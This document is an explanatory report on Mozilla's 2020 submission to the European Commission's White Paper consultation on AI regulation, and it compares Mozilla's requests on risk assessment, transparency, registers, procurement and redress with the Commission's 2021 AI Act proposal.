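# Mozilla's 2020 response to the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

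## What did the Commission propose in 2020, and how did Mozilla come to answer?

In June 2020 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, sent the European Commission its views on how the European Union (EU) should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission, the EU's executive, had asked for views in February, when it published a policy paper with options for a law. Mozilla wanted the law to rest on accountability, scrutiny, documentation and contestability (the ability of affected people and groups to challenge an AI system's effects on them and obtain redress). The EU had no general AI law at the time. The Commission proposed the current one, the AI Act, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

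### The White Paper and the consultation

In EU lawmaking, a White Paper sets out the Commission's ideas for action in some field and invites reactions. It is not binding and contains no draft articles. It matters because, with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, can amend or reject a proposal, but they do not write the first draft. Anyone who wants to shape that draft has to reach the Commission early, usually through a public consultation. The Commission weighs the answers alongside its own studies and has no duty to follow the majority.

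The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020 and set a deadline of 19 May for comments. It later extended the consultation to 14 June, according to its July 2020 results page. An online questionnaire covered three subjects: support for AI in the economy and public administration, options for a regulatory framework, and safety and liability. Respondents could also send written input. People outside the EU could take part, and according to the Commission's consultation page, answers arrived in all EU languages.

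The White Paper grew out of work that began in 2018, when the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021). The group's non-binding guidelines of April 2019 listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency, human oversight and accountability. More than 350 organisations tested the accompanying checklist, and their feedback indicated that in many sectors no existing law dealt specifically with transparency, traceability or human oversight. National governments had meanwhile begun to act alone. Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal and Malta a voluntary certification system, while Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban. The Commission feared that companies would soon face different rules in different countries.

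Much of the White Paper concerns investment, research and skills, with the aim of attracting over €20 billion a year for AI in the EU. A separate part, called the "ecosystem of trust", outlines a law, and Mozilla's comments addressed this part. The paper does not cover military AI.

### Which applications would count as high-risk

EU law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety already applied to AI in 2020, but the Commission worried about enforcing it. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may have no way to find out how the decision was made, and so no way to prove discrimination. Safety law also had gaps. It covered products but in principle not services, and it focused on the moment a product goes on sale, although software can change afterwards through updates or learning. The Commission concluded that a new law specifically on AI "may be needed".

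The Commission did not want the law to burden every use of AI, so it proposed to apply the mandatory requirements only to high-risk applications. An application would count as high-risk if it met two conditions.

One condition was that the application be used in a sector where significant risks could be expected, given the sector's usual activities. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the list would be reviewed periodically. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security.

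The other condition was that, even in a listed sector, the application had to be used in such a way that significant risks were likely to arise. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment scheduling system. Healthcare may well belong on the list, but a flaw in the scheduling system will not normally endanger anyone enough to justify legislation, so the system would stay outside the class. Software that helped to diagnose cancer in the same hospital would presumably be included. The Commission suggested judging a use by its impact on people: whether it has legal or similarly significant effects on their rights, whether it could cause injury, death or significant damage, and whether they can reasonably avoid its effects.

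Some uses of AI would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission named recruitment and other situations that affect workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance technologies. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by matching faces or other bodily traits against a database. An automated passport gate does not do this, because it only checks a traveller's face against one stored image of that person.

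Without these exceptions, the test would have missed serious risks in unlisted sectors. Few people would list clothing retail as a dangerous sector, yet a retailer that filters job applicants with a biased algorithm can shut people out of work. Other uses in unlisted sectors could also cause harm. The Commission left open how to treat them, adding only that it could consider further applications that affect consumer rights.

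### What the law would require

For the high-risk class the Commission sketched six kinds of requirement:

- Training data would have to be broad enough to cover the situations in which a system could become dangerous, and representative enough, for instance of gender and ethnicity, to avoid prohibited discrimination. Privacy would need protection too.
- Companies would keep records of how they selected their data and how they programmed, trained and tested the system. In certain cases they would keep the data sets themselves. Authorities could then trace a questionable decision back to its origin.
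- Information about a system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy would go above all to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Citizens would learn that they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious.
- Systems would have to be robust and accurate, which included producing reproducible results, coping with errors and withstanding attempts to manipulate the data or the algorithm.
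- Humans would oversee the system, to a degree that depended on the use. Only a human might refuse an application for social security benefits, for example, whereas a machine might refuse a credit card so long as a human could review the refusal afterwards.
- Remote biometric identification would have specific requirements of its own.

The biometric item was the least developed of the six. EU data protection law already prohibited processing biometric data to identify people, with limited exceptions. The Commission announced a European debate on "the specific circumstances, if any, which might justify such use" in public places, but proposed no new ban or detailed conditions.

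Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. Developers would be responsible for problems arising in development, and deployers for many of those arising in use. Companies from outside the EU would have the same duties when they offered AI products or services there.

The Commission favoured a prior conformity assessment, in which assessors would check that a system met the legal requirements before it was sold or used. Many products on the EU market already go through such checks. Assessors could test the system and examine its algorithms and training data, and a system that failed would need correction, for instance through retraining. Independent bodies designated by member states could carry out the work. The Commission acknowledged that a system that goes on learning may need repeated assessments, and that a duty to inform people is hard to verify in advance.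 National authorities would therefore also monitor systems already in use. In one sentence of its enforcement chapter, the Commission wrote that people harmed by an AI system should have effective judicial redress, whether or not the system was high-risk. It left liability to an accompanying report.

The Commission suggested a voluntary label for AI applications that were not high-risk. A company could choose to meet the requirements for high-risk applications, or a similar set, and receive a quality label to show its customers. The requirements would then be binding for any company that used the label.

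### How respondents answered

The Commission received 1,215 answers to the questionnaire. According to *A European strategy on AI* (Scalzo, 2021), a Commission official's slide presentation, 406 came from citizens, 352 from business and industry, 160 from civil society, 152 from academia, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others.

A higher figure, more than 1,250, is also cited. According to *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice in which the industry association AENEAS reproduces the Commission's summary, this figure covers all contributions, including position papers sent without a questionnaire. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) screened 408 position papers for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. That is far more than the difference between the two totals, so most respondents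 who sent a position paper must also have filled in the questionnaire. The study also analysed 6,667 free-text answers to 18 of the questions. Mozilla also attached a longer text to its response. In a separate submission on the EU's data strategy, Mozilla (2020) referred the Commission to the "narrative submission" in the annex.

Of the respondents, 42% saw a need for new legislation, 33% thought current legislation might have gaps, and only 3% considered it fully sufficient. Science|Business, a research policy news outlet, reported the 33% as supporting changes to existing laws. Respondents agreed far more about the dangers, with 90% rating breaches of fundamental rights as an important or very important concern and 87% saying the same of discriminatory outcomes.

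Respondents were divided over how far new duties should reach. Some 43% agreed that compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications, and 31% disagreed. Among business and industry respondents, 54.6% agreed, according to the Commission's overview, as quoted by Science|Business, so agreement among everyone else was below 43%. Wahl (2020) reports in *Commission*, a summary for the legal journal eucrim, that 60.7% favoured revising the Product Liability Directive to cover risks from certain AI applications. The directive is the EU law that makes producers pay for damage from defective products.

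These percentages cover only people who chose to respond, more than a quarter of them from business, so they don't represent opinion across the EU. The Commission still drew on them when it made its proposal. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which introduces the draft law, describes stakeholders as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". That is fair if it counts both the 42% who wanted a new law and the 33% who saw possible gaps in existing laws, but support for new legislation alone fell short of a majority.

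### Mozilla and the people behind its filing

Mozilla consists of the non-profit Mozilla Foundation and a company it owns, the Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox. The Foundation ran most of Mozilla's AI programme. It works through research, fellowships, public campaigns and alliances with other groups.

The programme was fairly new in 2020. A September 2018 review found the Foundation's strategy for a "healthier internet" too broad, and that November the Foundation settled on a narrower goal, "better machine decision making". By March 2019 it had renamed the goal "trustworthy AI", a term it took from the Commission's own expert group, according to Mozilla's wiki page *Foundation/AI*. Mozilla's short definition was AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", designed with privacy, transparency and human well-being in mind, and with accountability for any harm. The definition covered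 the deployment and results of AI systems as well as the systems themselves.

In May 2020, a month before the consultation closed, Mozilla released version 0.9 of a draft paper on AI and asked for public comment. The paper's two main ideas were agency, which meant building people's control into digital products from the beginning, and accountability, which Mozilla described as having effective ways to react if things go wrong, including government enforcement. Mozilla had also pressed YouTube over recommendations that spread misinformation and Facebook over the transparency of political advertising, and had spent about $4 million on art projects and fellowships exploring AI's impact on society.

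Mozilla focused on consumer technology, such as social platforms, search engines, apps and voice assistants. None of these appeared among the Commission's example sectors, and the White Paper acknowledged that Europe was relatively weak in consumer platforms. So although Mozilla shared the Commission's vocabulary, the two-part test might not cover the part of the market Mozilla came from.

Mozilla's filing combined insights from its work in Open Innovation and Emerging Technologies with the Mozilla Foundation's work on trustworthy AI in Europe. Mozilla (2020) published a summary of the filing, signed by Raegan MacDonald, on its policy blog on 22 June, eight days after the consultation closed. In it, Mozilla thanked its 2020 fellows for contributing to the filing and named eight: Frederike Kaltheuner, Fieke Jansen, Harriet Kingaby, Karolina Iwańska, Daniel Leufer, Richard Whitt, Petra Molnar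 and Julia Reinhardt.

Mozilla's fellowships support technologists, researchers, policymakers and artists, and several of these fellows worked inside other organisations. Leufer was at Access Now, a digital rights group, Iwańska at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish organisation that monitors surveillance, and Kingaby at Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups. Six of the eight also wrote or contributed to other submissions to the same consultation, which Mozilla later listed beside its own. One was a joint paper on public procurement, in which Mozilla and its partners, including the cities of Amsterdam and Helsinki, urged the EU to use public purchasing to make AI vendors more transparent and accountable. Because the Commission received so many related texts at once, any later change in the law is difficult to credit to the filing alone.

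Some of the fellows criticized the high-risk test in their own names. Kaltheuner argued that for certain groups, every application of AI carries an inherent risk of discrimination and exclusion, including applications the Commission would have left outside the high-risk class.

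## What did Mozilla ask for?

Mozilla advised the Commission to build the law around four "pillars": accountability, scrutiny, documentation and contestability. It added three detailed recommendations, all on accountability, because the consultation dealt mainly with that subject. Mozilla supported the Commission's aim of "human-centric" AI. It expected large benefits in fields such as medicine and food production, but had also seen AI amplify discrimination, undermine privacy and violate trust online. This account is based on Mozilla's own summary of the filing, a blog post of 22 June 2020, in which Mozilla described each pillar in a sentence or two and named possible legal instruments without working out their details.

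### The four pillars

On accountability, Mozilla asked for a law that protects people from the harms of certain AI applications. It thought this would probably take both new regulatory tools, such as the European Commission's risk-based approach, and better enforcement of existing rules, such as consumer protection law. The Commission had already made a lot of progress on this with its requirements and checks for high-risk applications. It had also said that companies should face punishment if their algorithms exploit consumers' behaviour in breach of existing rules. Mozilla mainly disagreed with the Commission over how to judge risk.

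Mozilla wanted individuals, researchers and governments to be able to scrutinise AI, which meant understanding and evaluating AI applications and the decisions based on them. It named inspection of algorithms, audits and transparency towards users as ways to do this. The White Paper offered the most to governments, whose authorities would be able to demand a company's records and test its systems. Testing centres would make independent audits possible. The Commission mainly offered individuals a notice that they were dealing with a machine. It proposed no right of access for outside researchers, and it wanted to protect trade secrets in the records.

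The AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, argued in its *Submission to the European Commission on “White Paper on AI”* (Kak, Richardson and Dobbe, 2020) that for many systems, researchers need only the inputs, the outputs and simple information about the algorithm. For others, an auditor may need the training data or a record of past decisions. The institute added that vendors often make sweeping claims of trade secrecy, which make it difficult to find bias or contest a decision. Karolina Iwańska, one of the Mozilla fellows, focused more on the people affected in Mozilla's post collecting the fellows' views. She proposed a general explanation of each system's aims, logic and risks, much like the key information on processed food or medicines. She also wanted anyone affected by a decision to be able to learn how the system took their own circumstances into account.

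On documentation, Mozilla wanted better awareness of where AI is in use, especially in the public sector. It suggested government registers of public-sector AI and human rights impact assessments during product design. The Commission had proposed neither measure. The records it wanted kept were for the authorities, and members of the public could not have used them to find out whether their local council had bought an AI system.

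An impact assessment also differs from the conformity assessment that the Commission had in mind. Suppose a city plans to use software to detect benefit fraud. In a conformity assessment, the assessor would check whether the finished software met the legal requirements, such as those on training data and accuracy. In an impact assessment, the city would study how the software might affect residents' rights, early enough to change the plan or drop it. Kak and colleagues considered the option of dropping it essential, so they wanted the assessment to begin without any commitment to using the system.

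Contestability was meant for people who had already been harmed. As an example of how they could seek redress, Mozilla gave collective action, in which many people bring a claim together. The Commission had supported effective judicial redress in general terms. It recognised that victims may lack the evidence to build a case and asked for views on whether to adapt the burden of proof in national liability law, but it did not propose collective action.

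In its submission on the EU's data strategy, dated 29 May, Mozilla (2020) had explained why individual claims would not be enough. EU data protection law largely protects individual rights, while the harms of large data systems may be "too pervasive to be tackled by single complaints". Individuals have much less power than companies and governments, and the average user already struggles with terms of service. In the benefit fraud example, if the software wrongly flags hundreds of people in one district, each receives a single letter and may never learn of the pattern.

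### Enforcing existing law

Mozilla's first detailed recommendation was to make full use of existing laws. It named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and two directives against discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, both at work and in areas such as education and housing. The Employment Equality Directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment.

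The Commission had listed both directives in the White Paper and agreed that they apply to AI, so Mozilla was asking for emphasis and enforcement more than a change in policy. But enforcement depends heavily on scrutiny and documentation, because victims need evidence.

Some respondents doubted that enforcement would be enough. In its questionnaire answers, *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, pointed out that current law does not prohibit AI discrimination on grounds such as financial status, so a lender's algorithm could disadvantage poor people as a group without necessarily breaking equality law. In a longer paper, EDRi (2020) also argued that new rules must reinforce the GDPR's protections. Industry saw less need for change. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) found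 "little to no gaps" in the safety and liability framework, though it accepted that guidance could reinforce the rules and that strict liability was possible in specific high-risk cases.

### Who should assess risk, and when

Mozilla's second recommendation concerned risk assessment, which was central to the White Paper. It asked the Commission to develop or clarify "how, by whom, and when" risk would be assessed. Mozilla wanted assessors to give weight to an application's context and use, and it called for diversity in the assessment process and comprehensive safeguards. It also argued that risk should not be the only tool, and suggested that the Commission consider moratoriums, which suspend a use of AI instead of attaching conditions to it.

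The Commission partly answered the questions of how and when with its two-part test and its planned checks before and after sale. It was vaguer about who would decide. The law would list the sectors, but the Commission did not say who would judge whether a particular use in a listed sector carried significant risk. If companies made that judgment, they would have a reason to find the risk low. Access Now (2020) saw this problem in the GDPR, which lets the organisation that processes personal data decide whether the risk is high enough to require an impact assessment, and called it a significant loophole.

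There is a serious case for the Commission's narrower approach. The Commission wanted the law to be effective but not so prescriptive that it burdened companies disproportionately, especially small ones, and it wanted to limit legal changes to clearly identified problems with feasible solutions. With an exhaustive list of sectors, a company whose sector isn't listed knows that the new requirements don't apply to it, apart from the named exceptions. The outcome of a test based on context is harder to predict, and a small firm may have to pay for legal advice to learn whether the law covers it. Existing EU law would still protect people against applications outside the high-risk class.

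Several Mozilla fellows, writing in their own submissions to the consultation rather than for Mozilla, thought that this approach would leave people unprotected. One objection was that an application that is low-risk for most people may be very risky for people who are marginalised because of, for example, race, disability or class. Frederike Kaltheuner therefore argued that no application is free of risk for certain groups. This is a strong objection to sorting applications by sector, since an application with a low average risk can still severely harm a minority. But it does not solve the problem of legal certainty, because companies would still need to know which groups to consider and how much harm is too much.

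Harriet Kingaby, writing with Neil Young of BoraCo, recommended that the Commission publish its theory of risk for public scrutiny, including provisions for vulnerable people and for monitoring "unknown unknowns". She was concerned that a measure against one risk can increase another. For example, a company might create a privacy risk by collecting data on ethnicity to check its system for bias. According to Mozilla, the Commission had not accounted for such interactions or said when an assessment must cover human rights, social and environmental risks.

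The fellows also argued in their submissions that risk should be assessed over a system's whole life, since it can arise long before an application is finished or after it reaches the market. This is only partly fair as a criticism of the White Paper, because the Commission did plan repeated checks and later monitoring, though mainly for systems already classed as high-risk. For an application that started outside that class and became dangerous through a new use, the Commission offered little beyond existing law and a periodic review of the list of high-risk sectors.

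Fieke Jansen, who contributed to the submission of the Data Justice Lab, proposed to replace the division into high-risk and other applications with four levels:

- High harm that the EU should ban.
- High harm that it should allow only under strict control.
- Medium harm that it should allow only with transparency, public deliberation and oversight both before and after use begins.
- Low harm that it should allow with oversight afterwards.

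The top level would rule out applications incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, however well a company managed the risks. Even the lowest level would bring some oversight, whereas the Commission proposed only a voluntary label for applications outside the high-risk class. Someone would still have to assign each application to a level, so Mozilla's questions about who assesses risk, and how, would also apply to Jansen's scheme.

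Kak and colleagues suggested a different test from the Commission's, covering every system that affects the opportunities, access to resources, liberties, legal rights or safety of individuals, groups or communities, whatever the sector. They warned against exempting technology just because it looks ordinary. A New York City task force had suggested that spreadsheets might deserve an exemption, although organisations had sometimes used them to automate decisions, with harmful results. The broader test would catch more harm, but it would also bring many more companies under the law.

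Critics disagreed with the Commission about how much leeway to give small firms. EDRi opposed blanket exemptions based on size, citing the facial recognition company Clearview AI as a small company that can cause harm. Access Now preferred practical help, and proposed national centres of AI expertise to help small and medium-sized firms carry out impact assessments and register their systems. This would make it easier for these firms to meet their obligations without exempting them, though governments would have to pay for the centres.

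### Biometric data

In its third recommendation, Mozilla asked policymakers to consider carefully how biometric data is collected and used, where possible through an open, consultative and evidence-based process. It wanted all AI applications that use such data to comply with the GDPR. This was close to the Commission's position, and the planned European debate was in line with Mozilla's request for consultation.

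Mozilla also asked the Commission to explore edge cases such as voice recognition. The Commission had limited its definition of remote biometric identification to continuous or ongoing use in public spaces, and listed fingerprints, faces, irises and vein patterns as examples of identifiers. A voice assistant that recognises family members at home would probably fall outside this definition because a home is not a public space. Under the GDPR, a voice recording counts as biometric data only if technical processing makes it possible to identify the speaker.

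Kak and colleagues wanted an immediate moratorium on developing and using products that claim to detect people's emotions from their tone of voice, facial expressions or way of walking. They argued that the science behind these products was questionable. Rules on identification alone might not cover them, because a system can analyse a voice without identifying anyone.

### Binding contracts for public buyers

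Mozilla also pursued accountability through procurement, which did not depend on a new law. The Mozilla Foundation worked on a joint procurement paper with Amsterdam, Helsinki, the AI Now Institute and Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Kak and colleagues annexed the full text to their submission.

The signatories said public bodies are often weak buyers of AI. Many lack the skills to audit what they buy. A system becomes more useful as it trains on a city's data, so changing suppliers becomes expensive. The vendor often owns the intellectual property, and can cite trade secrecy to withhold information and use broad indemnity clauses to avoid liability. Without clear rules on public oversight of these contracts, an agency can buy a system that affects many people without telling the public. The signatories pointed to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. A court in The Hague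 had found that the authorities' use of it violated the right to privacy.

The signatories wanted binding contract terms for buying AI because, they said, public bodies had largely not implemented the guidelines that governments and other organisations had already published. Amsterdam, together with Helsinki and outside experts, had begun drafting standard clauses in October 2019 for any algorithmic system that may significantly affect residents, visitors or local companies. The clauses would require suppliers to be open about procedures in every case, and to provide technical information and cooperate when the city ordered an audit or other inspection. The signatories also cited protections that a coalition of non-governmental organisations had recommended in New York, including waivers of trade secrecy, training for government staff, studies to validate a system's performance, and competitive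 bidding.

Mozilla asked the Commission to include contract terms that protect the public when it buys AI itself, and to help develop common European standards for public procurement of AI. The White Paper had called it essential for public administrations to "rapidly begin to deploy" AI and had promised a programme to support public procurement, but it had not proposed such terms.

Public bodies have considerable purchasing power. Amsterdam spends about €2 billion a year on procurement and Helsinki €2.5 billion, although only part of that can go to AI. Mozilla's announcement of the paper quoted Amsterdam's deputy mayor, Touria Meliani, who wanted anyone to be able to check how algorithms make decisions, including people without technical training. Contract clauses can achieve this sooner than a law can. But they bind only suppliers to the public sector, so they would not cover a private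 employer's recruitment software or a social media platform.

### How Mozilla compared with other civil society groups

Mozilla's requests had much in common with those of EDRi and Access Now, where the Mozilla fellow Daniel Leufer worked. They differed mainly in how much they wanted the law to require.

In its summary, Mozilla mentioned moratoriums as something to consider but named no application that it wanted to prohibit. A moratorium could allow a use to return later. Access Now gave the Commission a list of proposed bans that included indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing, general scoring of citizens, AI at national borders, and the use of AI alone to decide who receives essential public services. EDRi had a similar list and wanted to prohibit biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces without exception. Both groups held that no safeguard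 could make some uses acceptable, because those uses are incompatible with fundamental rights.

The groups also differed on impact assessments. Mozilla gave them as an example of documentation "where necessary". Access Now wanted them to be mandatory for all applications in both the public and private sectors, with the developer or deployer required to show that a system does not violate human rights. It also wanted the results to be as public as possible, with confidential material in a separate appendix, and open to challenge by affected people. EDRi asked for mandatory assessments during design, development, testing and deployment, with the power to halt a system that failed. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, also wanted them for all AI applications.

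A duty to assess every AI system would remove the loophole that allows a company to declare its own system low-risk. It would also require an assessment of a spam filter, which strengthens the Commission's concern about proportionality. Access Now answered that an assessment may find no risk to mitigate, and that the safeguards would depend on the result. It accepted a limited role for a risk-based approach when choosing safeguards after the assessment.

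Mozilla and Access Now were closest on registers. Mozilla suggested them for government AI. Access Now and the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch asked for an EU law requiring every member state to set one up. Public bodies would have to disclose each system's purpose, the logic of its model and its developer, and private organisations would have to do the same when a system significantly affected individuals, groups or society. EDRi wanted mandatory democratic oversight before public bodies deploy AI, but did not ask for a register in its questionnaire answers.

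The groups also differed on the Commission's wider strategy. Access Now accused the Commission of reversing its priorities by treating trust as a way to get more people to use AI. Leufer argued that uptake "should not be a standalone goal", particularly in the public sector, and EDRi rated the importance of promoting AI in the public sector at one out of five, the lowest possible score. Mozilla's summary contains no such criticism. Mozilla accepted the Commission's general aim and a risk-based law, and focused on what the Commission should add.

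## How much of it appeared in the AI Act proposal of April 2021?

On 21 April 2021, ten months after Mozilla sent its comments, the Commission published its draft of the AI Act. The draft addressed most of Mozilla's questions about risk and gave regulators wide powers to inspect AI systems. It offered much less to the people those systems affect, who would be able to look up high-risk systems in a public database but would gain no new right to complain or claim redress.

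### Four groups of AI uses

The draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), sorts AI uses into four groups:

- A few practices would be illegal. These were AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits weaknesses due to age or disability, if this is likely to cause physical or psychological harm; certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities; and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places.
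- High-risk systems would be legal if they met mandatory requirements on data, documentation, logging, information, human oversight, accuracy and security.
- For some systems, people would have to know that AI was at work. A chatbot would have to make clear that it was a machine, unless this was obvious, and anyone who used AI to make a deepfake (a realistic but false image, recording or video) would have to label it. People would also have to learn when a system was reading their emotions, or sorting them by age or ethnic origin, from their biometric data.
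- All other uses would stay free of new duties. The Commission dropped the White Paper's idea of a voluntary label and encouraged companies to write voluntary codes of conduct.

The ban on live identification went well beyond the White Paper, in which the Commission had only announced a debate. Under Article 5, police could still use the technology to search for specific victims of crime, such as missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects of listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Each use would need approval from a judge or an independent authority, in advance except in emergencies, and would be allowed only in countries that chose to permit it. The ban did not cover systems used by private companies, or by police to search recorded footage. These would count as high-risk and remain subject to data protection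 law.

### A list of uses in place of sectors

The Commission abandoned the two-part test of sector and use. A system would be high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed an outside check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. It would also be high-risk if its intended purpose appeared in Annex III, which listed uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the list contained uses whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so soon. Recruitment, which had needed an exception under the White Paper, was on the list.

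Mozilla had asked how, by whom and when risk would be assessed. Under the proposal, the Commission would review the list of high-risk uses every year and could add to it, subject to objections from the Parliament or the Council. It would consider how severe, likely and reversible the harm was, whether people could opt out, and whether their age or economic circumstances put them in a weak position. These criteria partly addressed the fellows' objection that a system may be safe for most people and dangerous for a few. A company could not remove a listed use from the high-risk class by declaring it harmless, which was the loophole Access Now had criticised in the GDPR.

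Under the proposal, the Commission could add high-risk uses only within the eight listed areas. None of these covered social media recommendations, search engines or voice assistants as such, so most of the consumer technology Mozilla worked on would not be classed as high-risk. For manipulative practices that the proposal did not ban, the Commission pointed to data protection, consumer and digital services law.

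### Checks by providers and authorities

Most duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system would manage its risks throughout the system's life by identifying foreseeable risks, including those from predictable misuse, testing the system, reducing the risks and telling the deployer what remained. The remaining risk had to be "judged acceptable". Article 9 does not specify by whom, but it would normally be the provider, since the provider runs the process.

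The Commission also dealt with Harriet Kingaby's concern that a measure against one risk can increase another. Providers would have to consider how the requirements interact. Article 10 would allow them to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, with safeguards such as encryption.

Providers would write technical documentation before a system went on sale and keep it for ten years. High-risk systems would also log events automatically, so that investigators could trace how a system had behaved.

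For most listed uses, the provider would carry out the conformity assessment itself, checking its own quality management, comparing its documentation with the legal requirements, and confirming that it had designed the system as documented. In the White Paper, the Commission had suggested that independent bodies could do this. In the proposal, it argued that outside certifiers had more experience with product safety, and that expertise in auditing AI was "only now being accumulated". More than half of the respondents who gave an opinion on enforcement, especially business associations, had favoured self-assessment followed by official checks. The Commission planned an exception for remote biometric identification systems, which an outside body would assess. But Article 43 lets the provider choose self-assessment if it has applied the harmonised European standards, so the exception is weaker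 than the memorandum suggests.

Self-assessment makes checks after the sale more important. Providers would monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents within 15 days. Article 64 would give the national authorities that supervise the market full access to the data used to train and test a system, and to its source code where necessary. They could have a dangerous system withdrawn even if it met every requirement. A company that broke the bans or the data requirements could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. These powers were strong, but the Commission estimated that supervision might need only 1 to 25 full-time staff in each member state, depending on existing structures. With so few people, an authority could examine only a small share of the systems on its market.

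### The requests and provisions compared

The table sets the requests in Mozilla's summary beside the provisions of the draft.

| Mozilla's request | Provision in the 2021 proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify how, by whom and when risk is assessed | The law lists high-risk uses, which the Commission can extend (Articles 6 and 7, Annex III); providers manage risk throughout a system's life (Articles 9 and 61) | Met |
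| Give weight to context and use | Duties depend on the intended purpose, including its context, as the provider defines it (Articles 3 and 8) | Partly met |
| Diversity in risk assessment | Voluntary codes may cover diverse development teams and stakeholder participation (Article 69) | Partly met |
| Tools other than risk assessment, such as moratoriums | Bans on four kinds of practice, but no moratoriums (Article 5) | Partly met |
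| Enforce existing data protection and equality law | Existing law still applies; authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand documentation (Article 64) | Met |
| Biometric applications comply with the GDPR | The GDPR still applies (recital 24) | Met |
| Explore edge cases such as voice recognition | Broad definition of biometric data, but no specific rule on voice (Article 3) | Partly met |
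| Transparency towards users | Notices for chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (Article 52) | Partly met |
| Inspection and audits by governments | Access to data, documentation and source code (Article 64) | Met |
| Scrutiny by individuals and researchers | Public database only (Article 60) | Partly met |
| Documentation of applications where necessary | Technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems (Articles 11 and 12) | Met |
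| Government registers of public-sector AI | EU database in which providers register, but deployers do not (Articles 51 and 60) | Partly met |
| Human rights impact assessments during design | No such duty | Absent |
| Ability to contest harm and seek redress | No right to complain | Absent |
| Collective action | No provision | Absent |

Voice recognition is a difficult case. A system that picks out strangers by their voices could count as remote biometric identification, because the definition covers any type of biometric data. The rules on emotion recognition are narrower, applying only to systems that use biometric data, which the Commission defined as data that make it possible to identify a person. A call centre that uses software to judge whether callers are angry might not even have to tell them, if the data the software extracts could not identify anyone. Kak and colleagues had wanted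 a moratorium on products of this kind, but the Commission treated emotion detection itself as high-risk only in policing and migration.

### What the Commission left out, and why

The Commission's general reason for limiting the law was proportionality. It had considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems but chose to impose them only on high-risk ones, to keep costs low and avoid slowing the adoption of AI. It estimated that a provider would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, for a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would spend an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where it was needed.

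These figures are a good argument against regulating low-risk systems such as spam filters, but a weaker one against Mozilla's requests that were missing from the draft, since the Commission could have limited those to high-risk systems too. Registering a system, for example, would probably cost a deployer much less than a year of human oversight. In its memorandum, the Commission did not explain why only providers had to register.

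The proposal's closest equivalent to an impact assessment was the provider's risk management, since the technical documentation had to describe foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. But a provider cannot know every place where a customer will use its system, and deployers had no duty to study the effects on people's rights before using it. They only had to use the provider's information in the data protection impact assessment that existing law required in some cases. That assessment focuses on the processing of personal data.

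The Commission relied on existing law for redress. It argued that transparent and traceable systems, together with strong official controls, would make effective redress possible for people whose rights had been infringed. It also planned separate initiatives on liability. Better records would help a court or an authority establish what went wrong, but the Commission designed the documentation for authorities, and no article gave affected people a right to see it. Outside the recitals, the draft mentions complainants only once, in an article on fines for EU institutions.

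### A city buys benefits software

Suppose a city buys software that assesses whether residents are eligible for housing benefit. It wrongly rejects people whose names are spelled differently across documents, many of whom are from ethnic minorities. Annex III lists this use, so the system is high-risk. The vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer.

The proposal would require the vendor to test and document the software, assess its own compliance, enter the product in the EU database and report any later malfunction that breached EU law on fundamental rights. Mozilla's requests might also have led the vendor to study the software's effects on human rights at the design stage, when a mistake with names is easy to correct. Good risk management under the proposal might uncover the same mistake, but the vendor would not have to publish what it found.

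The city would receive instructions describing the software's accuracy, its known risks and its performance for the groups it was meant to assess. Staff would have to follow the instructions, monitor the results and stop using the software if they had reason to think it presented a risk. The proposal would give the city no right to see the training data or the full technical documentation, so the city would still need contract terms like those Mozilla and its partners had called for in their procurement paper. The city would not have to tell residents about the software, whereas under Mozilla's requests a government register could have listed it. If the city had commissioned the software and put it into use under its own name, it would have been the provider and would have had to register it.

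A rejected claimant might never learn that software was involved, because the duty to give notice covers systems that interact with people, and this one only processes their files. Even a claimant who knew the product's name would not find the city in the database, which lists the vendor and the countries where the product is available, but not its users. The claimant could appeal the benefits decision as far as national law allows, or complain under the GDPR about the use of personal data, but the proposal adds no further right to an explanation or to complain. An equality body might help, since it could demand the documentation and, if that was not enough, request a technical test. Mozilla wanted claimants themselves to be able to understand and contest such a decision, if necessary together with others whom the software had rejected.

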